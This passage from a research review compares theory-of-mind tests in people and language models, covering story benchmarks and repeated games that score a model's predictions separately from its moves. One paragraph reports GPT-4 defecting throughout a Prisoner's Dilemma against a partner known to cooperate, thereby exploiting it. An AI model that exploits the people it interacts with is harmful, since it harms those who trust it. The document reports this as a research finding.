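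The signals increased activity in the right posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region towards the back of the temporal lobe that other researchers have linked to joint action and to following people's gaze. Without the signals, activity was higher in some regions associated with theory of mind and with mentally simulating other people's movements. Tylén and colleagues interpret the two patterns as an interactive mode and an observational mode.

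The participants could not affect the actor, so they were onlookers in both conditions. The nod and raised eyebrow also added movement that the other clips lacked. The experimenters checked that eye movements did not explain the result in the temporal sulcus, but they had complete eye-tracking data for only 11 people. Among those 11, the opposite result in the theory-of-mind and simulation regions weakened to a trend.

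Arousal is harder to exclude. Participants' pupils, which widen with arousal, were slightly wider when the actor gave the signals, and Tylén and colleagues accept that arousal might account for some of the brain activity. But pupils widened more when the actor faced the camera than when the actor was turned about 20 degrees away. This effect was larger than that of the signals, yet facing the camera did not increase activity in the temporal sulcus, which counts against arousal as the explanation. The same result also poses a problem for the idea of an interactive mode, because one would expect a person to be readier to respond when the actor is addressing her rather than somebody off screen.

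Redcay and colleagues have come closer to real interaction. In one of their experiments, which Tylén and colleagues describe, people in the scanner worked with a live partner over a two-way video link, and the two had to attend to the same thing. The main results were again in and around the right posterior temporal sulcus. Redcay and colleagues noted that participants may have moved their eyes differently in the different conditions.

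Later work from Redcay's laboratory tested whether people think about a live partner's mind even when they don't need to. Merchant, Alkire and Redcay (2022), in *Neural similarity between mentalizing and live social interaction during the transition to adolescence*, studied 72 children aged 8 to 14 rather than adults. The children guessed answers from hints that they believed came from either another child or a computer describing a fictional character. In each condition, half the questions were about what the peer or character would choose, and half were about physical facts. Each hint appeared about equally often in both conditions, so the wording could not explain a difference between them.

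In the temporal poles, at the front of the temporal lobes, activity patterns during exchanges with the peer resembled those when children thought about the character's mind. In much of the rest of the network that processes social information, activity differed between peer and character regardless of what the question was about. The first finding fits the idea that company prompts people to think about minds, but the temporal poles also store knowledge about particular people. Motivation could explain part of the second finding, because children in earlier studies found a live partner more rewarding than a computer. The peer did not exist, so Merchant and colleagues varied only what the children believed about the source of the hints.

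In *The Effect of Social Presence on Mentalizing Behavior* (Morgan, Carroll and colleagues, 2022), participants watched actors perform a hiding game, either in the room or on video, but did not play it themselves. In the harder of two experiments, a helper sees a ball go into one of four boxes and leaves. The hider then swaps two boxes, and the helper sometimes peeks without the seeker knowing. The helper comes back and marks a box, and the participant has to work out where the seeker will search, given what the seeker thinks the helper knows.

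When participants only watched the false-belief trials, about 36 per cent of their first looks went to the correct box with live actors and 18 per cent with recorded ones. When the experimenters asked them where the seeker would search, they did equally well with live and recorded actors. An easier version with 23 participants gave similar results, but most of them answered every question correctly, so it could not have revealed an advantage for live actors in their answers. Such an advantage would have been easier to detect in the harder version, which had 45 participants.

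Morgan and colleagues used the same actors and script for the live scenes and the videos, and told the actors to keep a neutral face and avoid eye contact. But participants wore eye-tracking glasses for the live scenes and sat at a desktop tracker for the videos. They pointed in one condition and pressed a button in the other. A live scene also fills more of the view than a screen does.

| | Same in both conditions | Different | Could a partner respond? |
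|---|---|---|---|
| Tylén and colleagues | Actors, objects, gestures | Eye contact, eyebrows, nod | No |
| Merchant and colleagues | Hints and questions | Belief that a peer sent the hints | No, the peer was simulated |
| Morgan and colleagues | Actors, script | Live or filmed; eye-tracker; way of answering | No, the actors followed a script |

Differences in attention could plausibly explain Morgan and colleagues' result. On about 10 per cent of trials in the harder experiment, people watching the video looked first at a box that had never held the ball, compared with 3 per cent for people watching live actors, so the video viewers may have been following the story less closely. Morgan and colleagues reply that greater engagement alone should have improved people's answers too. But people who are asked a direct question know what to attend to, so a live scene might no longer give them an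 advantage.

These experiments are reasonable evidence that social signals, the belief that somebody is there, and the presence of real people can each change how an onlooker's brain or eyes respond. They are poor evidence about interaction itself. Testing that requires a control like Schilbach's replay, in which the partner responds to only one of the two groups.

### Why one score is not enough

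Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave several different theory of mind tests to preschoolers, school-age children and adults. The correlations between tests were minimal in all three groups. If theory of mind were a single ability, people who did well on one test should tend to do well on the others.

Weak correlations need not mean that the tests measure different abilities, because unreliable tests correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. If two tests have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, where 1 means that a test is free of random error, the correlation to expect between them is

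observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁*r*₂)

Two tests of exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.5, would correlate at only 0.5. Low reliability is a concern for adult tests. In *The Lens Shapes the View*, Breil and Böckler (2020) note that critics have found low internal consistency in the Strange Stories, so people who do well on some of the stories do not reliably do well on the rest. Easy tests can also lower correlations, because scores hardly differ between people when nearly everyone gets full marks, as in Morgan and colleagues' first experiment.

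Unreliability can explain weak correlations between tests only up to a point, though. For two tests of the same ability to correlate at just 0.1, their reliabilities would have to average about 0.1, and tests that unreliable would be nearly useless anyway. Breil and Böckler think theory of mind consists of several related processes and different tests draw on different ones. They recommend giving people a range of tests and stating the reason for choosing each one.

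Adding up the results into a total does not solve the problem. For *k* tests with an average correlation of *r*, a standard estimate of the total's reliability is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If five tests correlate at 0.5 on average, their total has a reliability of 0.83. If they correlate at 0.1, the reliability is 0.36, and most of the variation in people's totals comes from what is specific to each test, including luck. Two people might then get the same total with different strengths, one being good at reading faces and the other at following a story about who knows what.

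Weak correlations also complicate the comparison between watching and taking part. If scores on a story test barely predict scores on an interactive game, this does not show that the two roles call on different abilities, because scores on two story tests may barely predict each other either. To learn whether the role matters, a researcher would have to give the same people at least two tests of each kind and check whether scores agree better within a role than across roles.

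## Question-and-answer tests of language models

A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Researchers can therefore give it any test of theory of mind they can put into writing, and most researchers use stories like the one about Sally. This makes the model an onlooker, like a child who hears the same story.

### From a story to a score

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, used 12 story templates in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Each template has 16 versions, which differ in whether the first character knows about the move, which place the story mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the final sentence refers to her belief ("she thinks the book is in the ...") or only to her action ("she goes to get the book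 from the ..."). The experimenters stop the story just before the last word and record the probability that the model gives to each place. For Sally, the score would be

score = log P(basket) − log P(box)

If the model gives "basket" a probability of 0.6 and "box" 0.2, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive score is correct if Sally missed the move and wrong if she knows about it. A model that always favours the place mentioned first, or always the place mentioned last, gets only half the versions right. But the last-seen rule gives the right answer whether Sally watched the move or missed it.

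Many benchmarks use multiple choice instead. For *CogToM* (2026), Tong, Yue and colleagues turned 46 kinds of psychological test into short scenes with four possible answers. Some models favour an option because of its position in the list, so the experimenters asked each question five times with the options in different orders and averaged the results. Guessing would give a score of 25 per cent.

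### The transparent bag

The early dispute was about whether models that passed such tests understood the stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks for a study by Kosinski, so that models could not have memorised them. Jones and colleagues cite the study's 2023 preprint, in which an early version of GPT-3 scored 40 per cent and GPT-4 scored 95 per cent. In the version published in 2024, GPT-4 scored 75 per cent, similar to six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the tasks did not measure it.

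In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe the label. Several other small changes led to similar failures, and Ullman argued that these failures should count for more than a high average score.

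Ullman did not give the altered stories to people. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave them to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models did worse, but the human participants' failures undermine the assumption that anyone with a theory of mind would find the changes trivial. The altered stories also require physical knowledge, such as knowing that people can see through transparent things.

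In their main experiment, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with 250 people on five kinds of test. All three models got almost everything right on the standard false-belief stories. In one story from the faux pas test, Jill has just bought new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. When the experimenters asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 often answered that the story did not make this clear. It was right every time when they asked instead whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, so its low score on the original question understated its ability to infer what characters know. LLaMA2-70B did better than the human participants on the original question, but its score overstated this ability. It apparently did well because it tended to attribute ignorance to characters in general, and "she didn't know" was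 always the correct answer.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles and gave them to models trained to reason at length before answering, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude. These models handled the changes better than models had in 2023. De Haan and colleagues think the newer models had become more reliable at finding the right solution, without acquiring a new form of reasoning about minds.

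### Scores in 2026

Tong and colleagues tested 22 models. The best, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80 per cent, compared with 45 to 55 per cent for the Llama 2 models of 2023. Average accuracy was between 90 and 100 per cent on most questions of the kinds used in earlier benchmarks, so these tasks no longer distinguish much between strong models. The models did worst on questions about what someone else can perceive, with a median score of about 20 per cent. That is below the score expected from guessing, so many models must have favoured particular wrong answers. GPT-5.1 also helped to write the questions, though people checked them.

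Researchers often make tests harder by adding layers of belief, but a longer question need not require more reasoning about minds. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, give the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, and know that they did, the answer is simply where the cake is. You and colleagues therefore count how many different events a reader needs in order to settle the successive layers of a question. If *s*₁ is the event that settles what Amy thinks, *s*₂ the event that settles what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on up to *s*ₖ, then

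effective order = number of different events among *s*₁, *s*₂, ..., *s*ₖ

In the story where Sally secretly watches through the window, the question "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" has an effective order of two. Anne's belief about where the marble is depends on the move, while her belief about where Sally thinks it is depends on the original hiding. If Sally had openly stayed to watch, both beliefs would depend on the move, and the effective order would be one.

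By this measure, many supposedly difficult questions are easy. Only 36.2 per cent of the second-order questions in the benchmark ToMi needed a separate event for each layer. The figure was 6.6 per cent for second-order location questions in ExploreToM and 2.5 per cent for fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM. Slater and colleagues adapted ExploreToM into tasks that a model has to act out.

You et al. wrote 1,000 questions that all need a separate event for each layer. In October 2026 they reported the following results for models that had to answer without reasoning first.

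| Layers of belief | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Mean of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92.0% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| Two | 62.0% | 33.0% | 44.6% |
| Three | 58.5% | 42.5% | 43.6% |
| Four | 32.5% | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Five | 36.0% | 21.5% | 21.9% |

With extended reasoning switched on, the four models averaged 60.5 per cent at four layers and 57.9 per cent at five. People got 33.3 per cent of the questions right overall and about 9 per cent of those with four or five layers. The comparison is rough because people could not reread the stories and saw only three of them, but it suggests that failing at four layers is poor evidence that a model lacks something ordinary people have. Many errors came from losing track of a layer. When Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, got a fourth-order question wrong, its answer would have been correct for a shorter version of the question 75 per cent of the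 time.

Varying how a character learns something also makes the tests harder, and it helps to exclude the last-seen rule. In *MuSeToM* (2026), Chan, Chung and colleagues describe Noor, who believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. She should change her mind if she tastes almond in the foam, but need not if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby. Of the models tested, MiniMax-M2.5 was best at judging whether a belief should change, with 86 per cent correct, and Kimi-K2-Thinking was best at identifying the resulting belief, with 75 per cent. Three graduate students scored about 94 per cent on both. The models often treated a conspicuous but weak clue as enough reason for someone to change her mind.

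A model can also answer a question correctly while being wrong about somebody else's belief. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, give the example of a story in which Alice moves a ball after Bob leaves. A model might correctly answer that Bob will look in the old place, yet also hold that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the new one. They therefore asked models to list all the relevant beliefs in a story. The best model scored 61.63 per cent on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect beliefs. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the reference lists and GPT-5 judged whether the answers matched them, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about which beliefs belonged on the list.

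### Do predictions and explanations fit together?

Most of these benchmarks score each answer separately. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), Muchovej, Royka and colleagues instead tested whether a model's answers could all come from one causal understanding of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. They tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024.

In the first set of stories, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about what each contains and likes at least one kind of fruit. The experimenters varied his beliefs, his desires and the actual contents to make 243 stories, and asked GPT-4o which container he would open. Its answers agreed best with a set of rules that combined beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. This was a fairly easy test, because those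 rules predict that he will open the nearby box 85 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o also identified some cases in which he should walk to the basket.

The second set had the same structure but replaced the fruit with films at a festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the character has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. If GPT-4o applied the same principles to both sets, its answers to matching stories should have agreed closely, but its predictions of actions correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

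The stories may not match as well as Muchovej and colleagues intended. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a different kind of burden from walking 50 steps, and someone with a coherent understanding of people might expect the wait to affect people's choices more. This objection does not apply to the third study, which compared GPT-4o's predictions and inferences within each set of stories.

Suppose Jason likes only oranges and believes there are some in the basket. He is equally likely to believe that the box contains apples or that it contains oranges. If a model predicts that he will go to the basket with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, then on seeing him go there it should infer

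P(believes box has apples | goes to basket) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

GPT-4o's inferences did not fit its predictions in this way. Muchovej and colleagues then tried a more lenient test, which required only that GPT-4o predict an action when given the mental state it had inferred to explain that action. GPT-4o did not consistently pass this test either.

These results are good evidence that GPT-4o's answers did not come from one stable model of Jason's mind. They are weaker evidence that it lacked the theory of mind that people have, because the study did not measure how consistent people are, and adults playing games for money often choose moves that don't fit their own forecasts. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to give similar results but tested only GPT-4o, which is now old.

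### Asking about action

Some benchmarks come closer to interactive tests by asking about behaviour or what to do, although the model still cannot affect anything. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Gu, Tafjord and colleagues wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers ask the model whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. She cannot see into the can, so the correct answers are that she doesn't know, will pay, and is behaving reasonably. A later version also tested newer models, including GPT-5.

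| Model | What Mary knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent on each question. GPT-4o's score of 15.3 per cent means it usually condemned people for ignoring something they could not have known. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on the last two questions but worse than the older o1-preview, so the gap did not shrink with every new release.

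Reasoning step by step did not always help, because a model could reason at length without considering what the character knew. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the snake was dangerous and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control. Reminding a model of its own answer about what the character knew helped more, raising GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on judging behaviour from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently use that answer once it was in the prompt, much as adults in the director task did better after seeing a worked example.

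*How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) asked models to choose whom to help. In one story, Owen leaves before Nathan moves a suit from a cupboard to a basket, and both men plan to use it soon. The model must decide who would benefit most from being told where the suit is. The answer is Owen, because he still thinks it is in the cupboard. The paper calls this kind of task Thinking for Doing.

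In mid-2023, GPT-4 answered 93 per cent of ordinary questions about such stories correctly but chose the right person only 50 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 26 per cent. The human figure, about 90 per cent, is the share of stories on which at least 19 of 20 raters agreed. GPT-4 did much better when the experimenters told it where Owen would look. Its score also rose to 71 per cent with a prompt that told it to predict future problems and then consider which action would help, without revealing the belief. Its main difficulty was apparently working out which belief mattered when it had not been asked about one. These results are historical, but they show why researchers should not treat a correct answer about a belief as evidence that a model will use it.

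### Matching answers and matching computations

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) trace much of the disagreement over these results to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Some researchers mean that a model gives the same answers as people, while others mean that it reaches them by the same computations. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with multiplication. A program that looks up every product in a table may give the same answers as someone who multiplies, but it has not learned to multiply. Kosinski's results mostly concern answers, and Ullman used altered stories to argue about computations, so both sets of results can be correct.

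Hu and colleagues prefer to study computations, partly because a company can improve a model's answers without changing how the model works. Training it on each published failure is like adding the missing products to the table. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing models that nobody updates after release. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* describes one such test, in which Trott and colleagues (2026) studied 41 models with public weights. Larger models were more sensitive to what characters knew. Later updates cannot explain that pattern, although the models might have seen similar stories in their original training.

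Failures can also mislead about what a model understands. Hu and colleagues point out that a written story makes every detail seem relevant. Somebody watching Sam pick up a transparent bag can ignore the label, but a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it. Similarly, a model might predict that Mary will report the mould in her crisps because stories usually mention a danger for a reason. The prediction would still be wrong, but because of a mistaken assumption about the story and not necessarily an inability to understand ignorance.

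Requiring a model to use the same computations as people is difficult because psychologists disagree about which computations people use. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) identifies components of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components do this for beliefs and for photographs taken before an object moved. Other components then retrieve the answer. This is evidence that the model did more than memorise false-belief stories. Whether it is also evidence that the model lacks theory of mind depends on whether people use more specialised computations, and Sahin and colleagues do not rule out that the model uses such computations too.

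### When an onlooker's answer is enough

Written tests let researchers change one detail at a time and give people and models exactly the same words. They are also cheap. For the false-belief stories, Jones and colleagues used data from an experiment that paid 1,156 people a dollar each to read one story, and 613 of the answers were usable. Tong and colleagues could ask a model more than 8,000 questions, each with the options in five different orders. An experiment on that scale would be much harder with live partners.

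In some uses, the model is an onlooker. If Lisa describes her visit and asks a chatbot why Jill went quiet, a varied set of written questions is a reasonable test of whether it can explain what happened. If she asks what to say to Jill next, the test should include questions about how Jill would respond to different messages. These questions can still be written, as long as Lisa does the talking. But if the chatbot talks to Jill itself, it also has to adapt to her replies, and Riemer and colleagues object that a model can predict a partner well without adapting to that partner.

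## Repeated games that score a model's predictions and its moves

When a child says that Sally will look in the basket, psychologists usually assume that the child would also use this prediction when dealing with Sally. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers cannot assume this of a language model, because its answer to one question may have little bearing on its answer to the next. They had models play simple games for many rounds against the same partner, and scored each model's predictions of the partner separately from its own moves. The contrast with people is a little overstated, since people often fail to make the best reply to beliefs they have just stated, but it is still a reason to measure prediction and action separately.

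### Prediction loss and regret

Suppose a game lasts T rounds. In round t the partner makes the move a_t, and the model predicts â_t. The measure of failure at literal theory of mind (predicting the partner) is

prediction loss = D(φ(a₁, ..., a_T), φ(â₁, ..., â_T))

Here φ picks out what the model must predict, which could be the partner's moves or the goals and beliefs behind them, and D measures how far the prediction is from the truth. In these games, φ leaves the moves unchanged, and D is the percentage of moves that the model predicts incorrectly.

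The measure for functional theory of mind (adapting to the partner) leaves predictions out. If the model earns r_t in round t, and a player who responded optimally to the same partner would have earned r*_t, then

regret = Σ (r*_t − r_t)

with the sum taken over all T rounds. Dividing by T gives the regret per round. A model that plays perfectly has no regret, whatever it predicted.

Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If the model's own regret is much higher than this player's, its prediction errors cannot explain the difference.

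### A partner that always plays Rock

In their version of Rock, Paper, Scissors, a win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The partner makes the same move for 100 rounds. If that move is Rock, the best reply is always Paper, which earns 1 point per round. A player who chooses at random wins, draws and loses equally often and earns 0 on average, so her regret is 1 point per round.

A player who acts on a wrong prediction loses either 1 or 2 points compared with a win. If she expects Scissors, she plays Rock and draws. If she expects Paper, she plays Scissors and loses. When both errors are equally common, the average cost is 1.5. Llama-2 70B predicted 96.8 per cent of its partner's moves, so the best replies to its predictions would have cost

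0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048

per round. Its actual regret was 0.971, about the same as for random play.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that keeps a table of what each move has earned and tries moves it has little data on. It started with no information about the payoffs, and its regret was 0.083, or about 8 points over the whole game.

| Player | Moves predicted | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
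|---|---|---|---|
| Table-keeping program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B, completing a text | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, completing a text | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, answering questions | 59.6% | 0.606 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3 70B, answering questions | 72.4% | 0.414 | 0.444 |
| Llama-3 70B, reasoning before it answers | 39.3% | 0.911 | 0.213 |
| Mistral Large 2, answering questions | 91.1% | 0.133 | 0.181 |
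| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

The program in the first row does well on both scores, although it has no concept of a mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also leaves the mechanism open, but requires an agent to behave as if it were tracking what others know and want. A model doesn't need to do that against a partner that always plays Rock, so low regret in this game is poor evidence of theory of mind in the usual sense. High regret is more surprising, because a player could have won by repeating whatever had worked.

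### Predictions that depend on the prompt

The gap for Llama-2 70B partly reflects how the researchers prompted it. To get its predictions, they gave it a record of the game that described every round in the same words and broke off the last line just before the partner's move. To get its own move, they ended the record with a question about which option it would choose. A model that is good at continuing repetitive text will complete the unfinished line with "Rock" again, whether or not it treats the partner as a player.

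Mixtral's accuracy at predicting its partner's next move fell from 96.7 to 59.6 per cent when it was asked a question instead of being given a sentence to complete. When both prediction and choosing a move were posed as questions, Llama-3 70B's regret was 0.444, close to the 0.414 it would have had by acting on its predictions. Mistral Large 2 came close to doing well at both tasks, though only in this game.

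A consistent player would give the same prediction however the question was worded, so this sensitivity can reasonably be taken as further evidence of inconsistency. But inconsistency is a different finding from knowing what a partner will do and failing to act on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the difference between the two scores as a "knowing-doing gap". The sentence completions are weak evidence that Llama-2 70B knew what its partner would do in any sense that could have guided its play.

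### Telling the model what its partner will do

If a model predicts well but fails to use its predictions, it should play better when it is told the partner's next move. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B the partner's next move, its regret was 0.238. The regret fell to 0.153 when they also told the model to maximise its points. Both figures are still higher than the program's 0.083.

In this condition the model has nothing left to work out about its partner and only has to find the best reply in a list of payoffs, so the remaining regret is not a failure to understand the partner. Because the researchers had replaced the moves' names with arbitrary letters, the model could not rely on knowing that paper beats rock.

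They suggest that the main difficulty is reasoning over a long prompt, and they tested this by removing parts of it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other ("defecting"), but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Removing the history of earlier rounds lowered Llama-3 70B's regret in this game from 0.767 to 0.206, and removing the payoffs lowered it to 0.241, which fits their explanation. But in Rock, Paper, Scissors, removing the history raised its regret from 0.153 to 1.275, which is worse than random play, while removing the payoffs lowered it to 0.103. The model apparently copied what had worked in earlier rounds and was bad at reading the payoffs, even in a short prompt.

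### Good play with poor predictions

The last row of the table shows the opposite gap. DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B is a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. It played about as well as the table-keeping program but predicted only 63.7 per cent of moves correctly. Acting on those predictions would have led to a regret of 0.544 per round, seven times its actual regret. Its moves evidently did not come from the predictions it gave when asked, and a prediction test would have underestimated how well it could play.

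The distilled model did much worse in Rock, Paper, Scissors when the partner reacted to it. In this "tit-for-tat" version, the partner always plays the move that beats the model's previous one. If the model has just played Rock, the partner will play Paper, so the model should play Scissors. A player who notices this can win every round. The distilled model predicted only 38.6 per cent of the partner's moves, not far above chance, and its regret was 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the program.

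Riemer and colleagues also report a regret of 4.789 for this model against a tit-for-tat partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that figure looks like a mistake. With their payoffs, a player who always cooperates with a partner that copies her last move earns 8 points a round. The worst sequence of moves still earns about 5, so regret should not be much above 3.

### Taking turns

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of this game. If both players chose football, GPT-4 earned 10 points and its partner 7. If both chose ballet, GPT-4 earned 7 and its partner 10. If they chose differently, neither earned anything. The partner was a program that alternated between football and ballet, starting with football, because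 people who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns.

GPT-4 chose football in every round. It therefore matched its partner five times and earned 50 points, whereas taking turns would have earned

(5 × 10) + (5 × 7) = 85

Its regret was 35 points, or 3.5 per round. Changing the payoffs, the labels and the cover story did not make it alternate.

However, when the experimenters asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's moves, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards. When they presented the same history as a game between two other players, it predicted correctly from round 3. Comparisons of a participant and an onlooker with the same evidence are rare. The onlooker did better in this one, but a two-round difference in such a short game is weak evidence that onlookers have a general advantage.

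The experimenters then asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, and it began to take turns in round 5. It matched its partner in eight rounds and earned 71 points, which reduced its regret to 1.4 per round. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played the Battle of the Sexes with GPT-4 prompted in the same way coordinated more often and earned about 0.74 points more per round than those who played with ordinary GPT-4.

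These results come from older models, and later ones differed widely in the same game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated rounds, while Llama 3.1 405B still largely failed to coordinate.

### Does predicting first help because the prediction is right?

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompt that improved GPT-4's performance can help even when the predictions are poor. The obvious explanation for GPT-4's improvement, that it had a correct prediction and needed a reminder to use it, may therefore not be right.

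In one game, the model played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's choices over 150 rounds. All three models tested both with and without a prediction step earned a higher average payoff when asked for a prediction first.

| Model | Payoff per round, ordinary prompt | Payoff per round, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
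|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |

Correct predictions cannot explain why DeepSeek and Gemini improved. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4 per cent of rounds, and an employer that adapts can easily exploit such a predictable employee. When it predicted first, it worked in about 40 per cent of rounds and switched between options far more often. Less rigid play alone may have raised its payoff. An experimenter could test this by giving a model random predictions and checking whether it still improves.

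### When ignoring a pattern is sensible

Random play in Rock, Paper, Scissors is defensible because it is the game's equilibrium strategy, meaning that if both players follow it, neither can gain by changing. An opponent can trap a player who always answers Rock with Paper, but can't expect to beat one who chooses at random. Riemer and colleagues agree that equilibrium play makes sense in a closed system of AI agents, but point out that models mostly deal with people and imperfect programs.

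The risk of answering a long run of Rocks with Paper is also small. Let q be the probability that the partner plays Rock again, and suppose that otherwise it plays Scissors, the worst case for the model. The expected payoff from Paper is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

which is better than the 0 from random play whenever q is above one half. After 50 Rocks in a row, it is hard to justify a lower estimate. A cautious player could also return to random play after a few losses. The defence fails completely when the model already knows its partner's next move, yet Llama-3 70B lost points even then.

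A more serious problem is that regret counts only the model's own earnings. Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that defected once and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again. When they told it in advance that the partner would defect only once, it defected throughout. Against a partner that will cooperate whatever happens, defecting earns 10 points a round instead of 8, so by this measure defection is ideal play. A model that understood its partner equally well but cooperated in return would get a worse score. Riemer and colleagues recognise that people won't want models to exploit them, and see this as another reason to measure how well models adapt.

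### Results from a newer model

The models that failed against constant partners were old and had open weights. A more recent experiment suggests that newer models can do much better. In September and October 2025, Sohail and colleagues tested GPT-5 in Rock, Paper, Scissors against three kinds of program that reasoned to different depths about the other player. GPT-5 earned more than the human participants against all three. It did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

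The conditions favoured GPT-5, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds and it had no time limit, while people had to remember those rounds and choose within three seconds. Even so, it clearly adapted to opponents less predictable than one that always plays Rock. The experimenters did not ask GPT-5 for its predictions, so the result doesn't show whether its moves matched them. In *EnactToM*, other recent models still report beliefs more reliably than they act on them, but the tasks require much more than choosing one of three moves.

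### Hints for a friend and an eavesdropper

The partners in most of these games follow fixed rules, so a model can succeed by learning those rules. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a board game in which players have to consider what others know. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits from 1 to 4 and gives a hint for the keyword matching each digit. Bob and Eve each try to work out the code from the hints. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she sees all the hints and codes from earlier turns. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and they win if they survive eight turns.

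Alice therefore needs hints that are clear to Bob and obscure to Eve. In a simplified form of Lupu and colleagues' analysis, the value of a set of hints is

β log P(Bob guesses the code) + ε log(1 − P(Eve guesses the code))

where β and ε, both between 0 and 1, reflect how much a mistake by Bob or a success by Eve would matter on that turn. Suppose both are 1. Obvious hints that give Bob a 95 per cent chance and Eve a 60 per cent chance have a value of −0.97, using natural logarithms. Subtler hints that give them 80 and 20 per cent have a value of −0.45, so Alice should choose those. If it is the last turn and Eve has not yet guessed a code, ε is 0 and the obvious hints are better.

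Human pairs won four of ten games against a Llama 3.1 70B Eve. The researchers then replayed these games with the same hints and a model as Bob. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking won 17 per cent of the replays, and GPT-4o won 3 per cent. Ten games are a small sample, and the hints came from people writing for a human teammate.

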